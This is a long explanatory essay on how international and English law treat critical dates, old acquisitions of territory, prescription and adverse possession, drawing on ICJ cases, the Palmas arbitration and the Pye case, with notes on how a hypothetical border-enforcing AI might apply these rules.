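The most recent of these cases concerns three islets off the west coast of Central Africa. The largest, Mbanié, covers about 0.07 square kilometres at high tide and has never had a permanent population. Gabon moved onto the island and stayed. Equatorial Guinea says that Gabonese forces seized it in August 1972, while Gabon says that it set up a small police station to protect its fishermen.

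The ICJ (2025) set no critical date when it decided who owned the islets. The court asked who owned them on 12 October 1968, the day Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain, because a new state inherits the borders its coloniser leaves. If Spain owned the islets that day, they passed to Equatorial Guinea. There was strong evidence that Spain did. In 1955, for example, France's foreign minister wrote that the Spanish had occupied Mbanié several times in fifty years without French protest.

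The judges also looked at what happened after 1968. In 1970 Equatorial Guinea issued a decree that described the islets as part of its territory and sent it to the United Nations, which circulated it to every member, including Gabon. The judges found no sign that Gabon had objected and used this as support for the position in 1968, much as Britain's counsel had wanted in the Channel case. International Law Blog's *The Notion of Title* (2025) treats this reliance on the conduct of states, including their silence, as one of the judgment's important contributions.

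Equatorial Guinea won the islets by thirteen votes to two. Gabon relied not on its presence there but on a supposed treaty of 1974, which the judges held was not a treaty. The case is therefore not a clear test of whether holding an island for fifty years can earn title. Legalbrief's *ICJ backs Equatorial Guinea in islands dispute* reported that Gabon would have to remove its soldiers.

On the mainland, the same judgment reached the opposite result. Spain had built roads, schools and clinics west of the Kie River, on land that a convention of 1900 had given to France, and Equatorial Guinea went on administering the area after independence. Part of the town of Ebebiyin lies on the side given to France. The ICJ kept the 1900 line because neither colonial power had changed it by the convention's procedure. It added that the two countries could still agree to move the boundary to suit local conditions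 and the people living there. An AI that keeps a ledger of voluntary transfers could also allow such agreed changes.

### A critical date with no court

South Korea controls a group of small islands in the Sea of Japan that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Japan also claims them, and proposed in 1954, 1962 and 2012 that the International Court of Justice should decide. South Korea refused each time, saying there is no dispute. The court can't hear the case without South Korea's consent.

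Miyoshi, who argues Japan's side, thinks the critical date should apply even to disputes that no court will hear. He offers two candidates, 1952 and the autumn of 1954, and prefers 1952. On 18 January 1952 South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, proclaimed a line around a large area of sea that included the islands. Japan protested ten days later, and South Korea replied in February with a claim of its own. In the autumn of 1954 Japan proposed going to court, and South Korea declined.

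The two dates are less than three years apart, but South Korea stationed armed personnel on the islands between them, in the summer of 1954. Their presence can count only if the date is set in that autumn rather than in 1952, and South Korea would still have to explain why an occupation that Japan was protesting against should count as peaceful. On Miyoshi's view, everything South Korea has done there since 1952 is legally worthless, including a lighthouse, a pier, a heliport, postage stamps and the registration of private residents.

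Miyoshi argues convincingly that South Korea can't end a dispute by denying that it exists, and the ICJ said much the same in a 1950 advisory opinion. His treatment of the years before 1952 is weaker. Japan incorporated the islands in 1905 and issued permits for hunting sea lions. Korea did not protest, and Miyoshi counts this against it. But Japan took control of Korea's foreign relations later in 1905 and ruled the country from 1910 to 1945. Miyoshi replies that Korea could still have objected in writing, though it is hard to see how it would have done so without its own foreign ministry.

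With a critical date of 1952, Japan's forty years of administration count as evidence, but South Korea's more than seventy years do not. That is reasonable if Japan acquired the islands fairly in 1905, but if taking them was an early step in taking Korea, a date that looks neutral would favour the conqueror. Judges would have to resolve this using the rest of the law on title, because the critical date can't settle it.

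A critical date also doesn't stop a government from building a heliport on disputed land. It only removes the legal benefit of building one, and a government that never expects to go to court wasn't counting on that benefit. An AI that enforces borders could change this if its designers let it rule on a dispute without both sides' consent.

### Protesting early

A government can partly choose the critical date, because a protest can fix it. Sending a protest letter takes little effort, so you might worry that a state could stop all its neighbours' later acts from counting as evidence by claiming everything they own.

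A state that has never administered a territory would gain very little by protesting early to fix the critical date. New activity after that date doesn't count for either side, and the protesting state would have no earlier record to rely on. The holder can go on patrolling and issuing licences as before, and those acts still count under the continuation test. An early protest mainly hurts a holder whose record is short. If a state occupied an empty island two years ago and hoped to have a respectable record after twenty, any new projects it starts in the next eighteen years may not count.

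Keeping quiet is much riskier. Indonesia's silence about the lighthouses helped Malaysia win Ligitan and Sipadan. In the Pedra Branca case, quoted by Roach, the judges warned that "silence may also speak" when another state's conduct calls for a reply. Careful governments therefore protest even about small things. A government that has recently taken an island also has good reason to say that nobody disputes its ownership.

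If an AI adopted this rule and governments knew about it, each would probably send a letter on the first day reserving its rights over anything its neighbours might be holding wrongly. The ICJ accepted something fairly close to this in its 2007 judgment, when it dated the dispute over the islands from a pleading in which Nicaragua had merely reserved its rights over "all the islets and rocks" it claimed in the area. These letters would give every existing dispute much the same critical date, around the day the rule was announced, so building up a record after that would not strengthen a government's claim.

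### What an AI could copy

The continuation test is the easiest part to turn into a procedure. An AI could log what each party does in each disputed place, with the kind of act, the date and the scale. For each kind of act k, let b be the party's average amount per year before the critical date and a the average amount per year after it. The AI then gives yearly credit for

min(a, b).

A state that ran two patrols a year before the date and now runs twenty gets credit for two, and a state that built its first heliport after the date gets no credit for it. This is stricter than the courts' test because it gives no credit even for innocent growth. If the population of a disputed island doubles and the government opens a second school, the school doesn't strengthen the government's claim, though the AI needn't stop anyone from opening it.

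Someone still has to write the list of kinds of activity. If "tourism" and "collecting turtle eggs" are separate kinds, the resort on Sipadan was new and gets no credit. If both come under "regulating the commercial use of the island's wildlife", Malaysia had been doing it since 1917, and the resort gets credit up to the cap. The designers should write the list before they know which states it will favour.

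Purpose is harder to judge. Sipadan needed looking after once divers started coming, but Malaysian officials may also have thought that a busy resort would help their territorial claim. An AI could read every memo in the ministry and find both reasons. The ICJ's test doesn't settle how to treat an act that has both an ordinary purpose and a legal one. The cap on credit makes the question less urgent, because a state can't gain by doing more than it did before, whatever its reasons.

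An AI might be able to date the crystallisation of a dispute by a simple rule, taking the first day on which both parties are on record as claiming the same place. This rule gives the same date as the courts did for Ligitan and Sipadan. It also does so for the French claims of 1886 and 1888 to the Ecrehos and Minquiers, provided the AI can tell a dispute about oyster fishing from one about who owns the islets. For Takeshima it gives February 1952, even though South Korea says there is no dispute.

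The rule works less well for the islands off Honduras. In 2001 Nicaragua only reserved its rights, and it didn't formally ask for the islands until the end of the hearings, so a strict reading puts the critical date years later than the ICJ did. A looser rule, requiring only that one side object to the other's claim, would fix that but cause a problem with Greenland. Nobody disputed Denmark's claim to Greenland until 1921, ten years before Norway issued its decree. The looser rule would move the critical date back to 1921, and anything new Denmark did there during those ten years would no longer count.

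## Judging old acquisitions by the rules of their own time

Once judges have fixed a critical date, they know which acts to count, but they still have to decide what legal effect each act had. The rules on this have changed greatly. In the sixteenth century, Spain and Portugal thought a captain could win an island for his king just by finding it. In 1850 a state could still gain a province by conquest, which is no longer possible. Intertemporal law deals with the choice between old rules and new ones. Its basic principle is that a court judges an act by the law in force at the time of the act, even if the dispute comes up centuries later.

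An AI that protects holdings would need some version of this principle, because many borders come from acts that would be illegal now.

### The island of Palmas

The island of Palmas, which its inhabitants called Miangas, lies about halfway between Mindanao in the southern Philippines and the nearest islands then held by the Dutch. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in December 1898, and Palmas was inside the lines drawn in the treaty. When Leonard Wood, the American general who governed that part of the Philippines, visited Palmas in January 1906, he was surprised to find a Dutch flag flying on the beach. After nearly nineteen years of letters, the American and Dutch governments agreed to let a single arbitrator, the Swiss lawyer Max Huber, decide who owned the island. His award is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928).

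Spain could cede only what it owned, so the case depended on who owned Palmas in 1898. The Americans relied mainly on discovery. A report from García de Loaísa's voyage suggested that the Spanish had seen the island in October 1526, but nothing showed that they had landed. Spanish officials later searched their records for any act of government there and found none.

The Dutch evidence was thin too, but it covered two centuries. In 1677 the Dutch East India Company signed a contract with the prince of Tabukan, on a larger island to the south, which made him its vassal and required him to keep Spaniards out. In December 1700 a Dutch ship landed at an island that was very probably Palmas, and the people there hoisted the prince's flag. The Company applied its criminal regulations to the island in 1701. The evidence has a gap between 1726 and 1825. In 1895 the islanders told a visiting Dutch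 official that no European had ever been there. By the following year they were paying Dutch tax (one list has 88 taxpayers at one florin each), and the Dutch had given their headman a coat of arms to display.

The Dutch may originally have taken Tabukan from Spain in breach of a 1648 peace treaty. Huber saw no need to decide this, because the two countries had accepted each other's existing possessions in a treaty signed at Utrecht in 1714. In effect, that treaty made 1714 the baseline and ratified any earlier seizure.

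### Huber's two steps

Both governments agreed that the first step was to judge the 1526 sighting by the law of the early sixteenth century. For the sake of argument, Huber accepted the version of that law most favourable to the Americans, under which seeing an island was enough to own it.

In the second step Huber separated the creation of a right from its existence. The law of 1526 governed whether Spain acquired the island, but Spain's right afterwards had to "follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". By the nineteenth century, a state could claim land by occupation only if it actually exercised authority there, so that other states and their citizens had someone to deal with. Spain had never exercised authority on the island, so whatever it gained in 1526, it had nothing left to cede in 1898. Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

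Write a for the date of acquisition and c for the critical date. A state has title at c if

it acquired the territory validly under the law of a, and it met the conditions for keeping territory under the law of c.

A stricter version requires the holder to meet the conditions at every moment between a and c. Huber didn't go that far, because he accepted that no government can act everywhere all the time. He found it sufficient that the Dutch were exercising authority in 1898 and had done so long enough that a rival could have noticed.

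The Netherlands would probably have won without the second step, because Huber also held that long and peaceful government can defeat even another state's older, complete title. If the evidence for both sides had been too weak, he would have preferred the beginnings of an occupation to a sighting alone. You can therefore accept his result and still doubt the doctrine that made the case famous.

### Does the second step make every title insecure?

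Philip Jessup, an American lawyer who later became a judge at the ICJ, objected to the second step in the year of the award. *Time factor and territorial disputes* (Distefano, 2018) summarises his worry that if owners must keep satisfying new conditions, almost no title is safe, and states will bring new claims whenever the law changes. Michael Akehurst later took a similar argument to its extreme in a textbook. He argued that if old conquests lapsed because conquest can no longer confer title, the descendants of European settlers would have to hand back North America, and the English would have to give England to the Welsh.

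Distefano replies that Akehurst confuses two kinds of rule. The ban on conquest concerns how a state may acquire territory, so it applies only to acquisitions made since the ban. Old titles must satisfy only the new rules about keeping territory. A state that has held a province for centuries has usually met those rules by governing it and signing treaties with its neighbours, so its title no longer rests on the conquest alone.

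The ICJ's 1953 judgment on the islets in the English Channel is consistent with this. France relied partly on the rights of its medieval kings. *The Doctrine of Intertemporal Law* (1980) quotes a passage in which the judges said that any such title had lapsed after the events of 1204 and could have no effect in 1953 unless a newer valid title had replaced it.

A second reply is that a state usually has to do little to keep its title to territory. A French lieutenant proclaimed sovereignty over Clipperton, an uninhabited Pacific atoll, in 1858. France then did nothing there for almost forty years, but an arbitrator still upheld its title against Mexico's claim. Crawford (2019) adds in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty* that courts don't presume that a state has abandoned its land, and that other states' recognition or silence also protects a title. He warns that requiring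 states to do too much to keep their titles might encourage threats to the peace.

These replies work when the holder can meet the new condition with a little more effort, such as sending an official once in a while, but not when no effort would be enough. The main example, which Distefano himself gives, is the European empires. They acquired most of their colonies validly under the law of the day, but he argues that they could no longer keep them lawfully once self-determination became a principle of international law. No empire could cure that defect by governing well. So Jessup was right that the second step can undo many titles at once, though few people would now want these ones restored.

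### The resolution of 1975

In August 1975 the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted a short resolution on the subject, the Institut de Droit International's *The Intertemporal Problem in Public International Law* (1975). It confirms the basic principle and then sorts rules by what they are about. Four of its categories matter most for territory:

- A rule about whether an act is lawful or valid applies to acts done while the rule is in force.
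- A rule about an existing situation applies to any situation that exists while the rule is in force, including one that somebody created earlier.
- A rule about an act's continuing effects applies to the effects produced while the rule is in force, even if the act is older.
- A rule about a period of time applies only if the whole period falls within the life of the rule.

The first category matches Huber's first step, and the next two serve much the same purpose as his second. The categories are clearer than his wording, but their effect depends heavily on how someone drafts each rule. "No state may take territory by force" is about an act, so it doesn't apply to the conquests of 1850. Changing it to "No state may hold territory taken by force" makes it about a situation, and it then covers every conquest in history whose results survive. Someone writing instructions for an AI could easily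 write the second rule while meaning the first.

Suppose the designers adopt a rule of prescription in 2030 that gives title after thirty years of open possession. Under the Institute's approach to the fourth category, nobody could gain title under the rule until 2060, so a party that had seized land in 2005 couldn't count its years of possession before 2030.

States may agree on different arrangements, subject to rules that no treaty can override. The Institute also recommended that every international instrument include an express rule for handling changes in the law. The same advice seems right for an AI's instructions.

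### Whose law was it?

The moral objection to intertemporal law is that conquerors wrote much of the law of the time. According to Crawford, until 1928 a treaty was valid even if one side had forced the other to sign it. A state could therefore invade its neighbour, dictate a treaty and own the land lawfully.

People lived on Palmas throughout the period for which the Dutch had evidence, but nobody asked Huber whether the island belonged to them. The American and Dutch governments had agreed that he could award it only to one of them. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration award, Huber held that contracts with native princes were not treaties and couldn't create rights as treaties do. He still counted them in favour of the Dutch, because they were a way of organising a colony. He also used the islanders' flags and taxes as evidence of which foreign government owned the island.

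Nigeria faced the same difficulty in 2002, in a case that Crawford describes. Britain had signed a treaty in 1884 with the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar, in the Niger Delta. Nigeria argued that the treaty had made Old Calabar a protectorate that kept title to its land, so Britain had no right to give any of that land to Germany in a 1913 boundary settlement. The ICJ disagreed, partly because Britain had not regarded Old Calabar as a state. That reasoning comes close to letting a colonial power decide what rights the people it colonised had.

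Judges don't always have to accept the colonisers' reading of the old law. In its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, the ICJ found that the territory had not been ownerless when Spain colonised it, because its people were socially and politically organised under chiefs who could represent them. This approach helps people whose ancestors had rights under the old law that the colonisers ignored, but not where the old law openly allowed the conquest.

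The case for judging old acquisitions by the rules of their own time is that applying later rules would leave borders permanently open to challenge. If the law of 2026 can cancel a border drawn in 1850, the law of 2100 can cancel one drawn in 2026, and no state can know what it must do now to keep its borders. Governments would have a strong reason to fight over who writes the next set of rules, and perhaps to arm themselves in case they lost. This is a good argument for leaving old borders in place, but it doesn't make the conquests fair. A conquered people might still be owed money or self-government within the existing border.

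### Guyana v. Venezuela

The ICJ is considering a case of this kind about the Essequibo region, which makes up about two-thirds of Guyana. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives Guyana's account in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026). Britain, which then ruled Guyana, agreed with Venezuela in 1897 to let a tribunal settle their boundary. The tribunal gave a unanimous award in 1899, a joint commission marked the line on the ground, and both sides signed an agreement accepting it in 1905. Venezuela then respected the boundary until 1962, when it declared the award void.

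Venezuela says the award resulted from a political deal. Its best-known evidence is a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its lawyers in 1899, which appeared in 1949 after his death. He believed the tribunal's Russian president had made a deal with the British arbitrators.

On Huber's first step, the judges would ask what made an award void in 1899. A corrupt bargain would probably be a defect under the law of 1899 or today. But if Venezuela showed that Britain had forced it to sign the treaty of 1897, that would invalidate the treaty only by modern standards. The second step favours Guyana, since Britain and then Guyana governed the region. According to Guyana Times' *Guyana, Venezuela border controversy*, Guyana's lawyers told the judges that Venezuela had complied for six decades without a protest. Venezuela could answer that it couldn't protest against a deal it didn't know about,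 but that would explain its silence only before 1949.

Guyana brought the case in 2018, and the International Court of Justice ruled in *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)* (2020) that it had jurisdiction. Both countries took part in the final hearings, which ended on 11 May 2026. Guyana's attorney general said he expected a ruling by January 2027 (Kaieteur News, 2026), and the court had not given one by early December 2026. *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reports that in November Guyana refused separate talks and promised to abide by the ruling. Venezuela's government again rejected the court's role, according to *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference* (De La Cruz, 2026). If Guyana wins, the court has no army to enforce the line, whereas a boundary-preserving AI could enforce it.

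### A table of rules or one modern standard

Designers could give an AI a table of what counted as a valid acquisition in each period and place, or they could have it apply today's law to every acquisition. Suppose one state conquered a neighbour's province in 1850, another did the same in 1950, and both still govern what they took.

| | Rules of each period | One modern standard |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of 1850 | The conqueror keeps the province, unless a later rule about keeping territory, such as the one against colonies, forbids it | The province goes back |
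| Conquest of 1950 | The province goes back, because the UN Charter of 1945 had banned conquest | The province goes back |

The two approaches differ only over the older conquest, but that difference affects much of the world map. Mexico ceded California in 1848 in a treaty signed while American troops held its capital. Under a modern standard, the treaty would be void and California would return to Mexico. But Mexico had inherited California from Spain, and Spain had taken it from the people who lived there, so the same standard would void Mexico's title as well. The AI would have to trace ownership back to the first inhabitants, who also fought one another for land, or stop at some date. Even with a single modern standard, it would still need a baseline date.

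The table avoids this regress, but it is hard to write. It needs a year in which conquest stopped being lawful. Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1936 would be valid if the designers chose 1945, but not if they chose 1928. The table also has to vary by place. In 1885 the colonial powers agreed that any of them taking new land on the coasts of Africa must notify the others, and Huber held that this duty didn't extend to islands in Asia. The hardest entry to write is who could own territory. If the designers adopt the views of European governments in 1850, an African kingdom may not count as having owned any. The test in the Western Sahara opinion, whether a people was organised and had leaders who could speak for it, would be a better default.

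For conquests, the table works much like a retroactive baseline set at 1928 or 1945, so announcing it wouldn't set off new ones.

The designers would also have to decide whether the rules about keeping territory can change after the AI starts work, and who may change them. A similar AI built in 1900 that applied only Huber's first step would have protected every colony permanently. Adding his second step would have made it release the colonies once the law required it. But the law changed partly because colonised peoples rebelled, and an AI keeping the peace from 1900 would have stopped those rebellions.

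## When long possession makes a holding secure

Judging every old acquisition by the law of its day is slow, and the evidence is often gone. The rule of prescription avoids most of this work by giving title to a party that has held something openly and without challenge for long enough, even if the original taking was wrongful. Common-law countries call their version for land adverse possession.

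Prescription works like a rolling baseline with a lag equal to the required period, so nobody has to choose a date.

### What a squatter has to show

English lawyers call anyone who occupies land without the owner's permission a squatter, even a respectable farmer with a tractor. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4*, the official guidance for England and Wales, requires three things of a squatter who wants the land:

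- *Factual possession.* The squatter alone has treated the land as an owner in occupation would. Fencing open ground is strong evidence of this.
- *Intention to possess.* The squatter means to keep everyone else out, including the owner, as far as the law allows. Squatters needn't believe that they own the land, or even want to own it.
- *No consent.* A tenant, or anyone else with the owner's permission, can't be in adverse possession while the permission lasts.

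Regularly walking across a field isn't enough, though it may eventually earn a right of way.

England set the period at 20 years in 1623 and cut it to 12 in 1874. It is longer against some owners (a squatter on Crown foreshore needs 60 years). Successive squatters can add their years together. If one sells to another after six years, the buyer needs only six more, because the period measures how long the owner has been out of possession. Periods in other countries vary so much that judges who compared them in 2007 found no clear pattern.

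### Twelve years of unanswered letters

The case that discredited the old English rule concerned 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire. The European Court of Human Rights set out the facts in *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2007). Pye owned the land and hoped to build on it. Its neighbours, the Grahams, used the land for grazing under an agreement that ended on 31 December 1983. Pye told them to leave and refused to renew the agreement because it thought grazing might hurt its chances of planning permission. In 1984 it sold them one cut of grass for £1,100, then did not answer their later letters. The Grahams carried on farming. They would have been willing to pay rent, but Pye never asked for any.

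By September 1996 the twelve years had passed. Pye was still the registered owner, but under the law of the time it held the land on trust for the Grahams. The British government valued the land at £785,000 in 1996 and £2.5 million in 2002. Pye put its loss at over £10 million.

Some of the judges who found for the Grahams disliked doing so. The trial judge called it "illogical and disproportionate" to take land from an owner whose name anybody could look up. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored it in 2002. Lord Bingham agreed without enthusiasm, pointing out that the Grahams had gained ownership of the land after using it for twelve years without paying.

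Pye took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges found by four to three that the law had violated Pye's right to property. A larger panel reversed that by ten votes to seven. The majority noted that the rules were much older than Pye's purchase, and that Pye could have stopped the time limit from running by agreeing a rent or going to court. Five of the dissenters objected that the law did not require anyone to warn Pye that it was about to lose the land.

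The majority was right that Pye could have saved its land with very little effort, but that isn't enough to justify a rule that transfers land worth millions of pounds because a company didn't reply to letters.

### A warning before the title goes

Parliament had already changed the law for registered land, too late to help Pye. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, most of which took effect in October 2003, no length of possession is enough by itself to end a registered owner's title. After ten years a squatter may apply to become the registered owner, and the registry then writes to the existing owner. The squatter gets the land if nobody objects, but the application normally fails if the owner does.

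According to the official notes on *Schedule 6* of the Act, the owner still has to start evicting the squatter or agree terms, such as a tenancy, within two years. A squatter who is still in adverse possession after that can normally apply again and win despite any objection.

The Act also lets a squatter succeed at the first attempt, despite an objection, in three situations. It may be unconscionable for the owner to object, for example because the owner knew the squatter was building there by mistake and let it happen. The squatter may have some other right to the land, such as an inheritance. Or the squatter may be a neighbour who made a reasonable mistake about the boundary.

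In *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a couple in County Durham who had used a strip of their neighbour's land as garden, because an earlier owner had put the fence in the wrong place, and later built part of a house on it. They reasonably believed the strip was theirs until about February 2018 but didn't apply for it until December 2019. The judges unanimously held that any ten years of reasonable belief during the possession was enough. Otherwise people would have to apply as soon as they discovered the mistake, which would encourage disputes between neighbours.

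### When the holder is a state

Kasikili, which Botswana calls Sedudu, is an island in the Chobe River that disappears under water when the river floods. Botswana and Namibia both claimed it. An Anglo-German treaty of 1890 had put the boundary in the river's main channel, and the ICJ decided that this was the northern one, which left the island in Botswana. Namibia also argued that even if the treaty was against it, it had gained the island by prescription. In the International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), Namibia listed four conditions for this, and Botswana accepted them:

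1. The state possesses the territory as a sovereign.
2. Its possession is peaceful and uninterrupted.
3. Its possession is public.
4. Its possession lasts for a certain length of time.

Namibia's main evidence was that the Masubia people, from its side of the river, had farmed the island for generations. It argued that German and South African officials had governed the area through Masubia chiefs, so the chiefs' authority over the island counted as the state's. The judges rejected this because the Masubia had farmed there as the season and their needs required, since before any colonial administration, and there was no proof that they were acting for a government.

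Namibia's claim also failed because the other side had objected. When South Africa, which then ruled Namibia, claimed the island in the late 1940s, the British authorities in what is now Botswana rejected the claim. In 1951 local officials agreed that the Masubia could go on using the island without affecting either side's legal claim, according to a summary of the International Court of Justice's 1999 judgment in *Case concerning Kasikili/Sedudu Island (Botswana v. Namibia)*. The Court ruled for Botswana by eleven votes to four.

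Both governments told the judges that international law recognises prescription. The judges said they didn't need to decide whether it does, because Namibia hadn't met the conditions it had itself set out for prescription. Kohen and Hébié, in *Territory, Acquisition*, say it is controversial whether the doctrine exists. Domestic law has a fixed deadline and a judge or registry to declare that ownership has passed, but general international law has neither. States can set a deadline by treaty, as Britain and Venezuela did for their boundary arbitration in the 1890s. Governments also avoid relying mainly on prescription, because doing so implies that the territory used to belong to the other side.

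Title passes through acquiescence, meaning that the old owner accepts the loss, either expressly or by staying silent when it ought to protest. Crawford takes this view too, and adds that prescription can no longer create rights out of illegal acts. In the Pedra Branca case, Singapore benefited from a 1953 letter in which a senior official of Johor wrote that Johor did not claim ownership of the island. Nigeria had no such letter when it claimed an area of Lake Chad that belonged to Cameroon. It had provided schools, health care and policing there, but the ICJ found for Cameroon because Cameroon had not accepted the change.

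For states, prescription is much closer to an agreed transfer than to a rolling baseline. An AI could record a clear acceptance in its ledger of transfers without a rule about how many years must pass. Silence is harder to record as acceptance, because the AI would have to know whether the silent party was free to object.

### Reasons that depend on poor records

In 1998 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, examined four common reasons for allowing adverse possession, which the European Court of Human Rights summarises. The rule protects people from stale claims and encourages owners to act promptly. It keeps land on the market when the owner has vanished. It protects people who have spent money on land they mistakenly thought was theirs. It also makes ownership cheaper to check, because a buyer needn't trace the deeds back for centuries.

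If the enforcer keeps perfect records, the last reason disappears, as the Law Commission thought it already had for registered land. The argument from stale claims also loses most of its force. After sixty years, a court might well evict the wrong person because witnesses have died and documents have burned. An AI that recorded the taking when it happened wouldn't have this problem, but it would for anything that happened before the recording began, which includes nearly every border dispute described so far.

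People also say that owners who fail to assert their rights deserve to lose them. But some of those owners don't know that anyone is on their land, and an enforcer that has noticed the squatter can tell them. The British government made a related argument in the Pye case, that land is scarce and the threat of losing it encourages owners to use it. This argument doesn't depend on records, but one of the dissenting judges answered that a tax could encourage use less harshly.

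Of the arguments for protecting long possession, reliance is the least weakened by perfect records. If a family has built a house on a strip of land and raised children there, knowing exactly who owned the strip in 1990 does nothing to reduce the harm of evicting them. But reliance doesn't justify a fixed period, because a family can build a house in the second year and a speculator can leave a field empty for fifty. It is also a weak argument for protecting people who knew all along that the land wasn't theirs. The five dissenters in the Pye case thought such a squatter might deserve protection from sudden eviction or from a bill for back rent, but not the land itself.

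### Waldron's waterholes

Jeremy Waldron gives a different argument for leaving some wrongful holdings in place. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he asks readers to imagine several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group unjustly forces its way into a second group's waterhole and refuses to share its own in return. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one both groups are using. The second group would now have to share its water even if its neighbours had never invaded, so the change in circumstances has superseded the original wrong and the invaders' presence is no longer unjust.

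The wrong itself can help change the circumstances. If the invaders had stayed at home, they might have reached another waterhole when theirs dried up. Now they have infants who have done nothing wrong and would die on the journey.

Waldron stresses that a holding can become secure because circumstances change, not because time passes. In New Zealand, the population has grown about twentyfold since 1840, and cities and farms now cover land that people once used very differently. He finds it hard to believe that justice still requires the same division of land as it did then, though he thinks the descendants of the people who were robbed may be owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation.

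If the argument works, it gives the taker less than prescription does. The invaders get a share of the water for as long as they need it, but not ownership of the waterhole. Rightful owners also become less secure, because the drought would oblige them to share with neighbours who had never wronged them. An AI that adopted this principle would have to track what everyone needs, and it would soon be redistributing property instead of protecting boundaries.

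Harrison (2021) replies in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that a change in circumstances may end the duty to give the land back, but not the separate duty to repair the wrong. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends redress against Waldron's thesis. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, accepts that unjustly acquired property can become justly held in limited circumstances, but finds it unclear whether the colonisation of Australia is such a case.

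If settled families can make a wrongful holding just, a state that seizes a province also has an incentive to move families in as quickly as possible. Waldron concludes that his thesis might eventually legitimise Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, but that nothing guarantees it. Harrison's distinction suggests a partial remedy. An AI could let the families stay but make the state that took the land pay its full value to the people who lost it, which would make seizing land to settle it much less profitable.

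### The odds of keeping what you take

A required period is supposed to deter people from taking land, because somebody may object before it ends. Let q be the probability that somebody successfully challenges the taking in any given year, and assume that q is the same every year and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The taking survives one year with probability 1 − q, and it survives T years with probability

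(1 − q)^T.

| Chance of a successful challenge each year | Taking survives 12 years | Taking survives 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 2% | 78% | 62% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A twelve-year period defeats most takers if the owner is alert, with only 28 per cent succeeding. Nearly four in five succeed if the owner is inattentive, and doubling the period barely helps. The period would have to be 63 years to bring their success rate down to 28 per cent, and no period would deter takers if nobody ever objected.

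Even takers who fail may gain from trying. If the only consequence is having to leave, the taker facing a 10 per cent annual risk gets on average about six and a half full years of free use during the twelve years. Deterring that taker requires back rent or a penalty as well as a long period.

Warning the owner works much better than lengthening the period. Let p be the probability that an owner who receives the registry's letter objects and then gets the squatter out or agrees terms. Ignoring the three exceptions, a squatter under the 2002 Act gets the land with a probability of about

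(1 − q)^10 × (1 − p).

With an inattentive owner (q = 0.02) and p = 0.9, the squatter's chance is 8 per cent. The value of p is a guess, but even at p = 0.5 the chance is only 41 per cent.

The formula treats q as fixed, but a calculating thief looks for a victim who is unlikely to object, or frightens one into silence. English law guards against some of this by not letting a squatter apply if the owner is detained in enemy territory or lacks the mental capacity to deal with the application. International judges have made similar allowances. According to Crawford, Cameroon did little to govern the Bakassi peninsula because it lacked the resources, and the ICJ refused to treat this as giving the territory up.

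An AI that only counted years, without such allowances, would be most likely to protect the holdings of whoever invaded a country with no allies and no working government, or drove out everybody who might complain. The period deters seizures only where owners can object and do. An AI could stop counting years while an owner can't object safely, and it could send the warning on the first day instead of after ten years. An owner who gets that warning, is free to answer it and still says nothing for twelve years has probably given up the land.

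## Why announcing a freeze sets off a rush

A freeze with a late baseline spares a land thief the years of possession that prescription requires. The thief only has to hold the land on the baseline date, and an AI will defend it from then on.

The announcement therefore makes holdings more valuable, even though they produce nothing extra. Suppose a valley earns R a year for whoever controls it, the interest rate is r, and the holder has a chance q each year of losing it. To the holder, the valley is worth about

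R / (r + q).

If an AI guards the valley, a holder's yearly chance of losing the land, q, falls to zero, and the land's value to that holder rises to R/r, the yearly income divided by the discount rate. With an income of 10 a year and both r and q at 5 per cent, the value rises from 100 to 200. A thief whom the neighbours would probably throw out within a year or two might have a q of 50 per cent, and for that thief the value rises from about 18 to 200. The people with the weakest claims therefore have the most to gain from a late baseline.

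How much rivals will spend to get the valley depends on whether the winner is the first to arrive or the last one left in control.

### Getting there too early

Suppose that whoever first occupies empty land owns it. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* shows the problem with this rule, using a model that the economist Yoram Barzel built in 1968 to study inventions. In Haddock's example, a farmer's labour and tools earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, the amount they could earn rises by 10 each year and reaches 200 in some future year t.

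The best time to move is year t, but a farmer who waits until then will find somebody else on the plot. Moving in year t − 1 costs only 10 in lost income and secures all the later gains. Another farmer will therefore move in t − 2, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, someone occupies the plot ten years too early and earns 100 in the first year instead of 200. The losses of those ten years exactly cancel the gains of all the years that follow, so nobody is better off than if the plot had never existed.

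When rivals compete to claim a resource first, they spend its rent, which is what it yields beyond the cost of using it, on the competition. Economists call this rent dissipation.

Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, give a more general version. Let R(t) be the yearly income from an asset, growing at a rate g that is lower than r, and let C be the one-time cost of claiming it. A claimant with no rivals waits until the income covers the interest on that cost:

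R(t) = rC.

Identical rivals can't afford to wait. One of them claims the asset as soon as its entire future income is worth C, which happens when

R(t) = (r − g)C.

If claiming an asset costs 100, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the asset's income grows by 5 per cent a year, a lone claimant waits until the asset earns 10 a year. In a race, somebody claims it when it earns 5 a year, almost 14 years earlier, and makes no profit.

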